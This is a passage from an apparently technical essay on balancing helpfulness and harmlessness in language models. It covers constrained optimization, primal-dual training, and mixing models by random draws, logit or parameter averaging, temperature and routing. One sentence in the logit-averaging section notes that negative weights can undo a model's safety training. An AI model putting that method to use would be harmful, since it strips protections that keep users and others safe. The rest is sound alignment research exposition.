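Suppose a developer sets a KL budget instead of a penalty, and A and B both stay within it. Their mixture M leaves part of the budget unused. If any policy C has a value pair that dominates M's, the developer can follow C with a small probability and M otherwise. The new policy's value pair dominates M's, because values are linear in the mixing probability. If the reference gives every response some probability, C's KL is finite, so the new policy stays within the budget when the probability of following C is small enough.

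M can therefore be on the Pareto front for the KL budget only if no policy dominates it, including policies that exceed the budget. No policy dominates M when refusing and complying are the only responses, because every policy's helpfulness and harmlessness scores then add up to 1, so using the rest of the budget can't raise one score without lowering the other.

How much a single policy gains over the mixture depends on the other responses available. The two specialized policies in the table each have a KL of 0.592 from the reference. A single policy with the same KL can reach (0.672, 0.672), compared with (0.536, 0.536) for the mixture. But if the partial answer is worth only (0.4, 0.4), no balanced policy can score above (0.5, 0.5), and the mixture of the two new single-objective optima already scores (0.495, 0.495). The equal-weight optimum at $\beta = 0.2$ then scores (0.477, 0.477),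 below the mixture, but its penalized score is still higher (0.472 against 0.446) because it stays closer to the reference.

Penalizing a mixture by the KL of its merged probabilities is not always appropriate. If the developer randomly draws one of the two models for each user, every user deals with a model whose KL is 0.592, about ten times the mixture's. If the penalty is meant to stop either network from producing garbled text, the relevant figure is each network's own KL, which mixing does not reduce.

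The formula for $\pi_w$ also suggests a different way to combine two tuned models. If both use the same reference and $\beta$, and $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, then raising each model's response probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling gives exactly $\pi_w$. In the example, the geometric average of the two specialized policies produces the last row of the table, while the ordinary average produces the mixture. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) starts from closed forms like this one to look for a way to serve any set of weights without retraining.

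### From weights to a limit on harm

Developers may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to choose weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) treats language model alignment as maximizing one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. If $C(\pi)$ is a policy's average harm and $b$ is the limit, the problem is to maximize $V_1(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi) \le b$.

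The usual method is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_1(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of harm. For a fixed price, the problem has the form already solved, so the best policy $\pi_\lambda$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big((r_1(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)$. A price chosen arbitrarily need not produce a policy that uses the limit well. If it is too low, the policy does too much harm, and if it is too high, the policy is less helpful than it could be.

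The right multiplier $\lambda$ minimizes the dual function $g(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$. This function is never below the best score that the limit allows, because the $\lambda$ term in $L$ is never negative for a policy that meets the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of $g$ and that best score.

When policies may be stochastic, there is no gap as long as some policy does strictly less harm than the limit allows, which is called Slater's condition. Plot each policy's average harm on the horizontal axis and its penalized helpfulness on the vertical axis. Because policies can be mixed, the upper edge of this plot is concave, so a straight line can touch it at the limit $b$ with no policy above the line. The slope of the line is the right price, and the best policy at that price has the same score as the constrained optimum. Slater's condition guarantees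 that the line isn't vertical. Without it, the price might have to be infinite. For example, a limit of zero harm needs an infinite price if the reference sometimes gives harmful responses, because they still have some probability under $\pi_\lambda$ at any finite price.

In practice, the condition is easy to meet if the limit is above the harm done by a model that refuses risky requests. The argument relies on mixing, so deterministic policies can still have a gap, as in the earlier example with ten prompts.

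The safety constraint limits only average harm. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) begin with a stricter rule, under which every response to every prompt must stay within the limit. They call this hard to solve with neural networks and, like many earlier studies, limit average harm instead, which is a much looser rule. In the ten-prompt example, the limit was 0.25, but the best policy always answered a request whose harm was 0.6, because refusals and safer answers elsewhere kept the average within the limit. The best policy also weighs harm against helpfulness at the same rate on every prompt, so a very helpful answer can outweigh a serious risk.

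### Why training can swing back and forth

Most methods adjust the policy and the penalty weight on harm together. They are called primal-dual methods because the policy is the primal variable and the weight is the dual variable. They improve the policy at the current weight, measure its average harm, and then raise the weight if harm is above the limit or lower it if harm is below. This process may never settle. If it does, the policy must meet the limit because, as *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the weight would otherwise still be rising.

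Suppose there is no KL penalty, the partial answer is again worth (0.7, 0.7), and average harmlessness must be at least 0.85. If we define harm as 1 minus harmlessness, average harm can be at most 0.15. Refusing has a harm of 0, the partial answer has a harm of 0.3, and complying has a harm of 1. As shown earlier, the best policy mixes refusing and the partial answer equally, which is worth (0.35, 0.85).

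With a penalty weight of $\lambda$ on harm, the partial answer scores $0.7 - 0.3\lambda$ and refusing scores 0, so they tie at $\lambda = 7/3$. Just below this weight, the best policy always gives the partial answer, and since its harm of 0.3 is over the limit, the weight rises. Just above it, the best policy always refuses, which causes no harm, so the weight falls. If $\lambda$ starts at 2 and each update adds the harm minus the limit, $\lambda$ goes to 2.15, 2.30 and 2.45, and then alternates between 2.30 and 2.45 forever.

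Over many rounds, training spends half its time on each of the two policies, which is exactly the mixture that solves the problem. But a developer who stops training and keeps only the latest policy gets either one that breaks the limit or one that never helps.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained problem in which no linear combination of the rewards induces the required policy. The case above has the same difficulty, because refusing and the partial answer score equally at the right Lagrange multiplier. The paper's solution is to keep updating the multiplier while the policy is in use and to let the policy depend on it. The policy then alternates between actions as the multiplier changes, and its actions over time match those of the best policy.

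A KL penalty removes the tie between refusing and giving the partial answer. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.2$, average harm just meets the limit when the weight on harm is about 2.34. At that weight, the best policy refuses 50.1% of the time, gives the partial answer 49.8% of the time and complies 0.06% of the time, and its average helpfulness is 0.349. A small error in the weight no longer causes a jump in average harm. At a weight of 2.1, average harm is 0.177, whereas without the KL penalty it would be 0.3.

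### Guarantees for the last policy

Even with a KL penalty, training can oscillate if its steps are too large. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a class of simple games to explain the problem. In the simplest, one player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$ while the other changes $y$ to lower it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. But if both players take gradient steps with step size $\alpha$ at the same time, $x^2 + y^2$ is multiplied by $1 + \alpha^2$ each round, so they spiral away from the equilibrium.

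The weight on harm can overshoot in a similar way. It keeps rising as long as harm is above the limit, so it may already be too high when harm reaches the limit. Standard guarantees for these methods cover only the average over all rounds, but developers normally release the last model. Li, Ju and Shroff therefore want a guarantee for the last iterate, meaning the policy and weight at the end of training.

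The method is "optimistic", meaning that it predicts the next policy and Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the harm penalty) and uses the predictions to correct each update. In the experiments, the multiplier changes by twice the current excess harm minus the previous excess. If harm was 0.15 over the limit last time and is 0.05 over it now, the change is −0.05, so the multiplier starts to fall before harm reaches the limit, whereas an ordinary update would raise it again.

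The last policy and Lagrange multiplier provably approach the optimum, and the upper bound on a measure of their distance from it shrinks by a fixed factor each round. The proof requires Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference model that gives every response at least some minimum probability. When the policy is a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that training ends near the best policy such a network can represent.

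The remaining error depends on how accurate the updates are and on the probability of the least likely response, which is tiny for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one must have a probability below $10^{-450}$. The theorem may therefore be of little use for full-size models.

The first test of the optimistic method used one prompt with two responses. The more helpful response could have a probability of at most 0.3, which was exactly its probability under the reference policy, and $\beta$ was 0.05. The best policy was therefore the reference itself. The optimistic method converged to it, while standard updates with the same step sizes kept oscillating.

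They then trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 27,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the standard method on both objectives in the final evaluation. However, they chose large steps to make the standard method unstable, so the result doesn't show that optimistic updates help when the steps are well tuned. The experiment also used optimistic updates only for the weight on the safety constraint and trained the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, so it didn't test the exact procedure in the theorem.

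Earlier work on simpler decision problems supports the basic idea. In the experiments of *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), an optimistic method approached the best policy without oscillating, while one earlier method designed to dampen oscillation ended far from it.

Adding an entropy bonus is another way to stabilize training, but it lowers the reward somewhat. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares the best policy with the bonus to the best policy without it. Its inequality implies that if the policy with the bonus meets every constraint exactly, the loss in reward is at most the strength of the bonus times the difference in entropy between the two policies, so a weak bonus lowers the reward only slightly.

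### Primal-dual training from comparisons

Du and colleagues accept a guarantee that covers only average harm. Their method first uses DPO to train a model on comparisons of helpfulness. Inverting the formula for the KL-penalized optimum then gives a way to calculate, from this model's probabilities, how much more helpful one response is than another. For a given weight on harm, the method trains a second model on comparisons of harm, using the first model to account for helpfulness. It samples responses from the second model, estimates their average harm from human judgments, adjusts the weight and repeats. Developers need to train only two models, whereas several earlier methods require three because they use separate reward and harm models.

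After $K$ rounds, the method returns one of the $K$ policies, drawn uniformly at random, so its output is a random mixture. The shortfall in penalized helpfulness and the excess harm both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, apart from errors caused by limited data. To get this guarantee in use, a developer would have to keep all $K$ models and draw one at random for each request.

In their experiments, Du and colleagues evaluated single models, which this guarantee doesn't cover. They trained some with a fixed penalty of 1, 2, 3 or 4 per unit of harm. They trained another by starting from the model with a penalty of 2 and adjusting the penalty over 20 training steps, which took less than an hour. The penalty rose while harm was above the limit and then fell.

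On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, they report that their models beat every other model they compared. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, the model with the adjusted weight on the safety constraint came second to Beaver-v3, which needs three trained models and much more memory.

The table gives scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set for models with different limits on harm. For each of the two middle models, the last column gives the average harmlessness of choosing randomly between the first and last models, with the probabilities set so that average helpfulness matches the middle model's.

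| Limit on harm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmlessness of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −12.34 | 2.47 | |
| 1.495 | −9.96 | −3.05 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | −4.26 | −4.54 | −2.21 |
| 1.6 | 1.66 | −5.63 | |

Both middle models lie below the chord, which is impossible for exact optima with a plain average and a KL penalty. Twenty steps were probably too few to reach the optimum, which would also explain why changing the limit by only 0.005 moved helpfulness by almost 6 points.

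The scores are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. On the same test set and with the same scoring models, the model with a fixed weight of 3 on the safety constraint scored 0.14 on helpfulness and 10.60 on harmlessness. It therefore beats three of the four models in the table on both objectives, although the paper reports that adjusting the weight gave a large improvement over a fixed weight of 2.

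### Setting the price without retraining

A developer can also find the multiplier $\lambda$ before any training and then train the model only once. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ to write the dual function explicitly, which leaves a convex problem in $\lambda$ alone. Li, Ju and Shroff object that a real network may not reach the policy that the formula describes, in which case this $\lambda$ may be wrong for the network.

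Chittepu and colleagues avoid training altogether. The slope of the dual function at price $\lambda$ is the limit minus the average harm of $\pi_\lambda$, so the function is lowest where average harm equals the limit, unless a price of zero already meets it. Average harm never rises as the price goes up, so a binary search can find the right price. The rate at which harm falls is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\lambda(\cdot \mid x)}\, c(x,y)\big].$$

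A higher price therefore reduces harm only if the policy still gives responses of varying harm to the same prompt.

The weight $\lambda$ on harm is estimated from several responses that the reference model generates for each of a small set of prompts. The estimate is then used in best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest $r_1 - \lambda c$. The estimate provably approaches the correct $\lambda$ as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the bound on its error is very loose. With rewards and harms between −1 and 1, $\lambda$ at most 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, one error term is more than $10^{17}$ divided by the square root of the number of responses per prompt.

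The experiments are more encouraging. They used versions of two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, and a public safety dataset called BeaverTails. When the penalty on harm was set below the method's estimate, the models exceeded the limit on average harm. When it was set higher, they met the limit but gave up more helpfulness than necessary. The same happened with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

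For the smaller Llama model, the estimated penalty weight on harm was 0.6. A test on 1,024 prompts compared this weight with weights of 0 and 2, using separate reward and harm models as judges. At a weight of 0, responses were highly harmful. A weight of 2 made them only slightly more harmless than 0.6 did and reduced helpfulness too much. Best-of-$N$ with a weight of 0.6 gave the best trade-off of the methods that leave the model unchanged, but a model trained with reinforcement learning did better.

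When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, the weight on harm made almost no difference to either score. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and harm models. Du and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4, which tended to rate safer models as more helpful on safety-related questions. Another possible explanation is that the weight changed the responses in ways that affected the reward and harm models' scores but that few readers would notice.

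## Ways to mix two behaviours in one language model

One way to combine two models is to draw one at random and let it write the whole response. Developers also average two models' next-token probabilities, logits or parameters, or change a single model's temperature to make it more or less random. All of these methods can produce behaviour between that of a bold model and a cautious one, but only drawing a model for each response guarantees a value pair on the chord between the two models' value pairs.

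| Operation | What the developer does | Resulting value pair |
|---|---|---|
| Draw for each response | Picks A or B at random before the first token | Always on the chord |
| Averaging probabilities | Averages A's and B's next-token probabilities with constant weights | On, above or below the chord |
| Averaging logits | Averages the scores from which the models compute those probabilities | On, above or below the chord |
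| Averaging parameters | Averages the numbers inside the two networks and runs the new network | On, above or below the chord |
| Changing the temperature | Sharpens or flattens one model's probabilities | Depends on the model's existing probabilities |

### Drawing a model for each token

Averaging next-token probabilities also mixes models at random, but with a new draw at every token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, prove that sampling from the average is equivalent to picking one model at random, with the averaging weights as probabilities, and sampling the next token from it. Because only one model has to run at each step, generation was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as when computing the average.

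Suppose a response has two tokens, model A always writes the token "a", and model B always writes the token "b". If we choose between the models once, at the start, with equal probability, the response is "aa" half the time and "bb" half the time. If we choose again at each token, all four strings are equally likely, so half of the responses are "ab" or "ba", which neither model writes on its own.

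If one policy always writes the token "a" and the other always writes "b", a two-token response is "aa" or "bb" when the model picks a policy once per response. If "aa" is full compliance, with a helpfulness and harmlessness score of (1, 0), and "bb" is a refusal, with a score of (0, 1), picking each policy half the time gives an average of (0.5, 0.5). Picking again for each token also produces "ab" and "ba". The average is then (0.6, 0.6) if those are good partial answers that score (0.7, 0.7), but only (0.45, 0.45) if they are poor ones that score (0.4, 0.4).

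Real models adapt to the preceding text more than A and B do. A model that reads "I'm sorry, but" will usually go on to refuse, even if it would rarely have started that way itself. If both models repeated whatever the first token was, equal weights would produce "aa" and "bb" half the time each, just as a single draw does. The outcome therefore depends on how each model continues openings that the other one wrote. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes the risk that one model may give high probability to a token that another gives low probability, and that this token then changes the text from which both continue.

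### How one model can reproduce a single draw

One model can reproduce the draw for each response if the weights change as the text grows, as in the step-by-step construction described earlier. Let $h$ be the response so far, and let $A(h)$ be the probability that A begins its response with $h$, which is the product of A's token probabilities. If the draw picks A with probability $\alpha$, the random mixture begins with $h$ with probability $\alpha A(h) + (1-\alpha)B(h)$. The same formula holds for the text that is one token longer. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that the next token is $v$:

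$$M(v \mid h) = \frac{\alpha A(h)\,A(v \mid h) + (1-\alpha)B(h)\,B(v \mid h)}{\alpha A(h) + (1-\alpha)B(h)} = w(h)\,A(v \mid h) + \big(1-w(h)\big)\,B(v \mid h),$$

where

$$w(h) = \frac{\alpha A(h)}{\alpha A(h) + (1-\alpha)B(h)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $w(h)$ is the posterior probability that the draw picked A, given the text so far. It equals $\alpha$ before the first token. In the two-token case with a fair draw, $w(h)$ starts at 1/2 and rises to 1 after an "a", because B never produces "a". The second token must then also be "a", so "ab" never appears and, by symmetry, neither does "ba".

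The weight changes less sharply when both models can produce the same opening. Suppose A opens with "Sure" 80% of the time and B does so 10% of the time, and both otherwise open with "Sorry". If A is chosen with probability 0.3, the mixture opens with "Sure" with probability $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$. After "Sure", A's weight rises to $0.24/0.31$, or 0.77. After "Sorry", it falls to $0.06/0.69$, or 0.09. With a constant weight of 0.3, B, the cautious model, would write 70% of the tokens even in a response that opened with "Sure".

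Each token multiplies the odds on A by the ratio of A's probability for that token to B's. The weight on A therefore tends to settle near 0 or 1 once the two models would write recognizably different things. Where they would write the same thing, the weight does not change, and its value does not affect the output.

A developer can replace A and B with a single new network by training it to predict the next token in responses sampled from the random mixture. The best possible predictor has exactly the probabilities $M(v \mid h)$. How close a real network gets depends on its capacity and training.

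Researchers have used posterior weights for years to improve text prediction. *DEMix Layers* (2021) gives a network separate components for domains such as medicine and news, and recomputes the probability of each domain at every step from the text so far. *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) applies Bayes' rule in the same way to separate expert models. In its tests, the posterior was concentrated on a few experts, so running only those barely reduced performance. Both methods can estimate the starting weights from other text because they are designed to infer the domain of the current text. A developer who wants a particular point on the chord instead has to keep the starting weight at $\alpha$ for every response.

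The equivalence between one draw at the start and suitable random choices along the way is a case of Kuhn's theorem, which Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. In game theory, a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random and follows it, while a behavioural strategy randomizes at each decision. By Kuhn's theorem, either kind can reproduce the other's outcome probabilities if players remember everything they have seen and done. Main and Randour note that the theorem also holds for Markov decision processes. They add that the equivalence fails for strategies with finite memory, where choosing a plan at random at the start is strictly less powerful than randomizing at each step.

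A language model satisfies the memory condition as long as it can read the whole conversation. If the developer draws one model for an entire conversation, the posterior over which model was drawn depends on all the earlier replies. The user's messages aren't themselves evidence about the draw, because each message is equally likely under every model, given the text before it. A model that can no longer read the start of a very long conversation can't calculate the correct posterior from the remaining text.

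### Averaging logits

A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so averaging logits multiplies powers of the probabilities. With weight $w$ on A, the next token has probability

$$P(v \mid h) = \frac{A(v \mid h)^{w}\, B(v \mid h)^{1-w}}{\sum_u A(u \mid h)^{w}\, B(u \mid h)^{1-w}}.$$

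Averaging two models' logits gives a normalized geometric mean of their probabilities. Suppose the only possible responses are to refuse or comply, and model A refuses with probability 0.2 and model B with probability 0.9. The odds of refusal are 1/4 and 9, and their geometric mean is 1.5, so averaging the logits with equal weights gives a refusal probability of 0.6. Choosing between the models at random with equal probability gives 0.55. Both methods give helpfulness and harmlessness values on the line between those of refusing and complying, but at different points.

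With more responses, the pair can leave that line, because a geometric mean favours responses that are fairly likely under both models. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "consensus-seeking" in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. The geometric mean gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under either model, while an ordinary average keeps every response that either model might write. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, the geometric mean of two specialized policies gave the partial answer more often than either policy did. The result was above the chord when that answer scored (0.7, 0.7) and below it when it scored (0.4, 0.4).

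Averaging logits can also make a response much more likely just because both models give it some small probability. Suppose that at each of two positions, A writes "a" with probability 0.99 and "b" otherwise, while B writes "b" with probability 0.99 and "a" otherwise. Averaging their logits with equal weights makes "a" and "b" equally likely at each position, so "ab" appears a quarter of the time, although each model alone writes it only about 1% of the time.

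The geometric mean has a theoretical justification. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that if training penalizes a policy for its distance from several reference models at once, the exact solution uses their normalized geometric mean as its reference. This mean is taken over whole responses, but decoders usually apply it token by token, which gives different results.

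Chan and colleagues use GPT-2, an early language model, to illustrate the difference between multiplying the probabilities of whole responses and multiplying token by token. They took 200 completions that fitted both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored each by the product of its probabilities under the two prompts. Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, whatever follows it. Scores from a prompt that asked outright for a physicist and author had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response scores, but only 0.090 with the token-by-token scores. To get closer to the whole-response product, the team uses sequential Monte Carlo, a method that generates many partial responses in parallel and keeps reweighting them.

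Chan and colleagues found that multiplying the models' token probabilities consistently did better in accuracy tests than averaging them. Picking one model at random for each response could not have matched the gains they report over the best single model.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* also reports results that choosing among the models at random could not produce. Its method combines the logits of three models from the Tülu family and picks the highest-scoring token at each step. The table compares its scores at nearly equal weights with the average scores expected from choosing a model at random with the same weights.

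| Model or combination | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxic output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTülu-2-7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Tülu-2-HH-13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Tülu-2-Ultra-13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| Random draw | 48.9 | 42.7 | 31.7 | 2.0 |
| Logit averaging | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |

Logit averaging scored higher than all three models at reasoning but lower than all three at coding. Other weights avoided the drop in coding. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 at coding, higher than the coding model itself. A developer therefore has to test each setting, whereas the average scores for a random draw can be calculated from the models' own scores.

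Logit weights can also be negative, which can push a combination beyond the range between the two models. In a safety experiment in the same paper, putting all the weight on the more helpful model gave scores of 7.28 for helpfulness and −8.26 for harmlessness. A weight of 4 on that model and −3 on the safer one raised helpfulness to 8.68 and lowered harmlessness to −13.78. Someone with access to both models could use negative weights to undo safety training.

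*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) blends the logits of a tuned model with those of its reference model, which approximates training with a different KL penalty. Weighting the two equally, for instance, approximates doubling the penalty. Running both models at every token doubles the time and memory, so the paper suggests combining the models' parameters as a substitute that uses less of both.

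### Averaging parameters

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of one network on different rewards and then averaged the copies' parameters. Changing the averaging weights gives a range of trade-offs without more training, and the averaged network takes no more compute to run than a single copy. Their working hypothesis was that the averaged network scores at least as well on every reward as the same weighted average of the copies' scores, which means it lies on or above the chord.

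Experiments with LLaMA-7B, an early open model, tested parameter averaging on writing summaries, answering technical questions and acting as an assistant, with two reward models for each task. The averaged networks' scores lay above the straight line between the two specialists' scores, and came close to those of networks trained separately for each weighting of the rewards. Measured by the area between the front and an ideal point, where less is better, averaging was slightly worse than separate training on news summaries (0.367 for averaging, 0.340 for separate training) and slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 and 1.186).

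The hypothesis depends on a shared starting point, and Rame and colleagues say that it fails for networks trained from scratch. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* proves that even with a shared start, the best policy for a given weighting need not be among the averaged networks. It also gives a simple example in which averaging fails. The attention layers of a language model multiply two matrices together, so reversing the sign of both doesn't change the network's behaviour. But averaging the original network with the reversed copy sets both matrices to zero. The chord between the two networks is a single point because they behave identically, yet their average behaves differently.

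If two networks differ only in their final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their logits, because the logits are linear in that layer's parameters. If the networks also differ in earlier layers, those differences pass through nonlinear steps, so the two methods agree only roughly, if at all.

Later comparisons, including Panacea's, are less favourable to parameter averaging. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* reports that logit averaging achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging when three objectives were weighted equally.

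*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compares merged models with models trained directly for particular weights on reward and harmlessness. Across all the target weights, the merged models came closer to the directly trained models on the two scores combined than the nearest already-trained models did. But at a weight of 0.9 on reward, the merged model's reward fell far short of the target. The models came from a single training run with one random seed, so the size of that shortfall is uncertain.

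*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests mixing coefficients for helpfulness and verbosity, including some outside the usual range of 0 to 1. It reports broader coverage and smoother trade-offs than DPO on mixed data, which gives only one trade-off per training run.

### Changing the temperature

Temperature needs only one model. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule: at temperature $\tau$, raise each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescale so that they add up to 1. For a single choice between refusing and complying, with refusal probability $p$, the new refusal probability is

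$$\frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}.$$

If $p$ is 0.6, a temperature of 0.5 gives $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$, or about 0.69. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and the refusal probability becomes 1. A temperature of 2 moves it towards an even chance, to about 0.55. (This is the same as averaging the model's logits evenly with those of a model that finds every option equally likely.)

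Temperature is a poor way to choose a trade-off because it pushes different prompts in different directions. If a model refuses one prompt with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.6, a temperature of 0.5 changes these probabilities to 0.31 and 0.69, and greedy decoding changes them to 0 and 1. The average refusal rate stays at one half throughout, even though greedy decoding makes the model's choice on each prompt deterministic.

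Greedy decoding from one network cannot reproduce a random mixture of behaviours on a single prompt. Suppose a developer trains a network to imitate such a mixture and it succeeds perfectly, refusing a certain prompt 60% of the time when sampled. Under greedy decoding, it will always refuse that prompt. If the developer instead picks A or B at random and then decodes greedily, the mixture is preserved, because the random choice happens outside the networks. The mixture's value pair lies on the chord between the value pairs of A and B under greedy decoding.

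Temperature also has a different effect when applied to whole responses instead of individual tokens. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.4, always in the same words, and complies with probability 0.6, in one of ten equally likely wordings. The first token determines whether it refuses. At a temperature of 0.5, the ordinary token-by-token rule lowers the probability of refusal to 0.31. Applying the same temperature to whole responses squares the probability of each one, giving 0.16 for the refusal and 0.0036 for each of the ten compliant responses. After rescaling, the probability of refusal rises to 0.82.

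*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the ordinary rule and the whole-response rule agree only if the rescaling factors along a response multiply to the same constant for every response, which is rare. In a two-token example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the answers that begin with an uncertain token have a total probability of 0.308 under the ordinary rule and 0.213 under the whole-response rule. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that the whole-response rule favours tokens that lead to a few likely continuations, while the ordinary rule can favour tokens whose probability comes from many unlikely ones.

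Developers nearly always use the ordinary rule, which requires almost no computation. Sampling from the whole-response version is much harder, and according to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, existing methods don't do it accurately with a realistic amount of computation.

### Choosing by prompt instead of by chance

A developer with two models can also let the prompt decide which one responds. Suppose that a router sends prompt $x$ to A with probability $\alpha(x)$, and let $\bar\alpha$ be the average of these probabilities. If A and B score $a_i(x)$ and $b_i(x)$ on objective $i$ for that prompt, the combination has value

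$$V_i = \bar\alpha\, V_i(A) + (1-\bar\alpha)\,V_i(B) + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\alpha(x),\; a_i(x) - b_i(x)\big).$$

The first two terms give the point on the chord that a random draw would reach if it used A equally often. The covariance is the router's gain or loss relative to that point. It is zero if the router ignores the prompt, positive if the router tends to choose A where A's advantage is largest, and negative if it tends to choose A where that advantage is smallest.

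In the toy case, A answers every prompt and scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, written (1.0, 0.8). B refuses every prompt and scores (0.0, 1.0). Choosing A at random for 80% of prompts and B for the rest gives (0.8, 0.84). Using A for the benign 80% and B for the risky 20% gives (0.8, 1.0). A router that misroutes a tenth of each kind of prompt averages (0.74, 0.98), while random mixing with the same helpfulness has a harmlessness of 0.852.

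Fu and colleagues make a similar connection for single tokens, where averaging with constant weights corresponds to a router that chooses at random. They expect a trained router to do better, though this adds a training step.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) experimentally compares informed and random assignment of training episodes to a small set of policies. Each episode comes with a weighting of the objectives. The method assigns the episode to the policy with the highest expected score under that weighting, and each policy learns only from its own episodes. The control assigns episodes at random to the same number of policies. This is only indirect evidence about deployment, because the router selects a policy based on the weighting, not on what a user has asked.

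They also prove that for a fixed linear weighting, the best single policy in the set is at least as good as any random mixture of them. Random mixing can therefore help only when the goal isn't a fixed weighted sum, for example when the goal is to maximize helpfulness under a separate limit on harm.

On ten robot-arm tasks, learned routing succeeded 85.6% of the time and random assignment 81.3%. The differences were smaller for language models. The table gives the hypervolume (higher is better) for two small models on two public datasets of feedback on responses.

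| Model and dataset | One policy | Random assignment | Learned routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HelpSteer2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, UltraFeedback | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HelpSteer2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, UltraFeedback | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Learned routing clearly beat random assignment in only one of the four cases, and in that case random assignment did worse than a single policy. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues moved two goals further apart in a simulated environment and measured how much routing reduced the total reward lost during learning. The reduction was zero when the goals coincided, 5.8 at a separation of 2, and 36.0 at a separation of 8. The covariance formula likewise gives no gain from routing between two policies that score alike on every prompt.

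## Refusal as a choice among three responses

A router that chooses between answering and refusing each prompt would naturally base the choice on risk, the probability that the person asking would use the answer to do harm. Suppose an answer is worth 1 unit to a well-meaning user and does 9 units of harm if the user is malicious. At risk $p$, answering has an average net value of $(1-p) - 9p$, which is positive only when $p$ is below 0.1. The best policy therefore answers below a risk of 10% and refuses above it. If harm weighs $H$ times as much as help, the threshold is $1/(1+H)$.

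### Correct refusals and false refusals

People disagree about $H$, so it helps to see the effect of every possible threshold. Suppose a model can sort requests into only three levels of risk.

| Risk level | Share of benign requests | Share of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| High | 5% | 60% |

A policy that refuses only high-risk requests refuses 60% of the requests it should refuse and falsely refuses 5% of benign requests. If it refuses medium-risk requests too, these figures rise to 90% and 20%. With false refusals on the horizontal axis and correct refusals on the vertical axis, the possible thresholds give the points (0, 0), (5, 60), (20, 90) and (100, 100), in percent. On this plot, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, points higher and further left are better.

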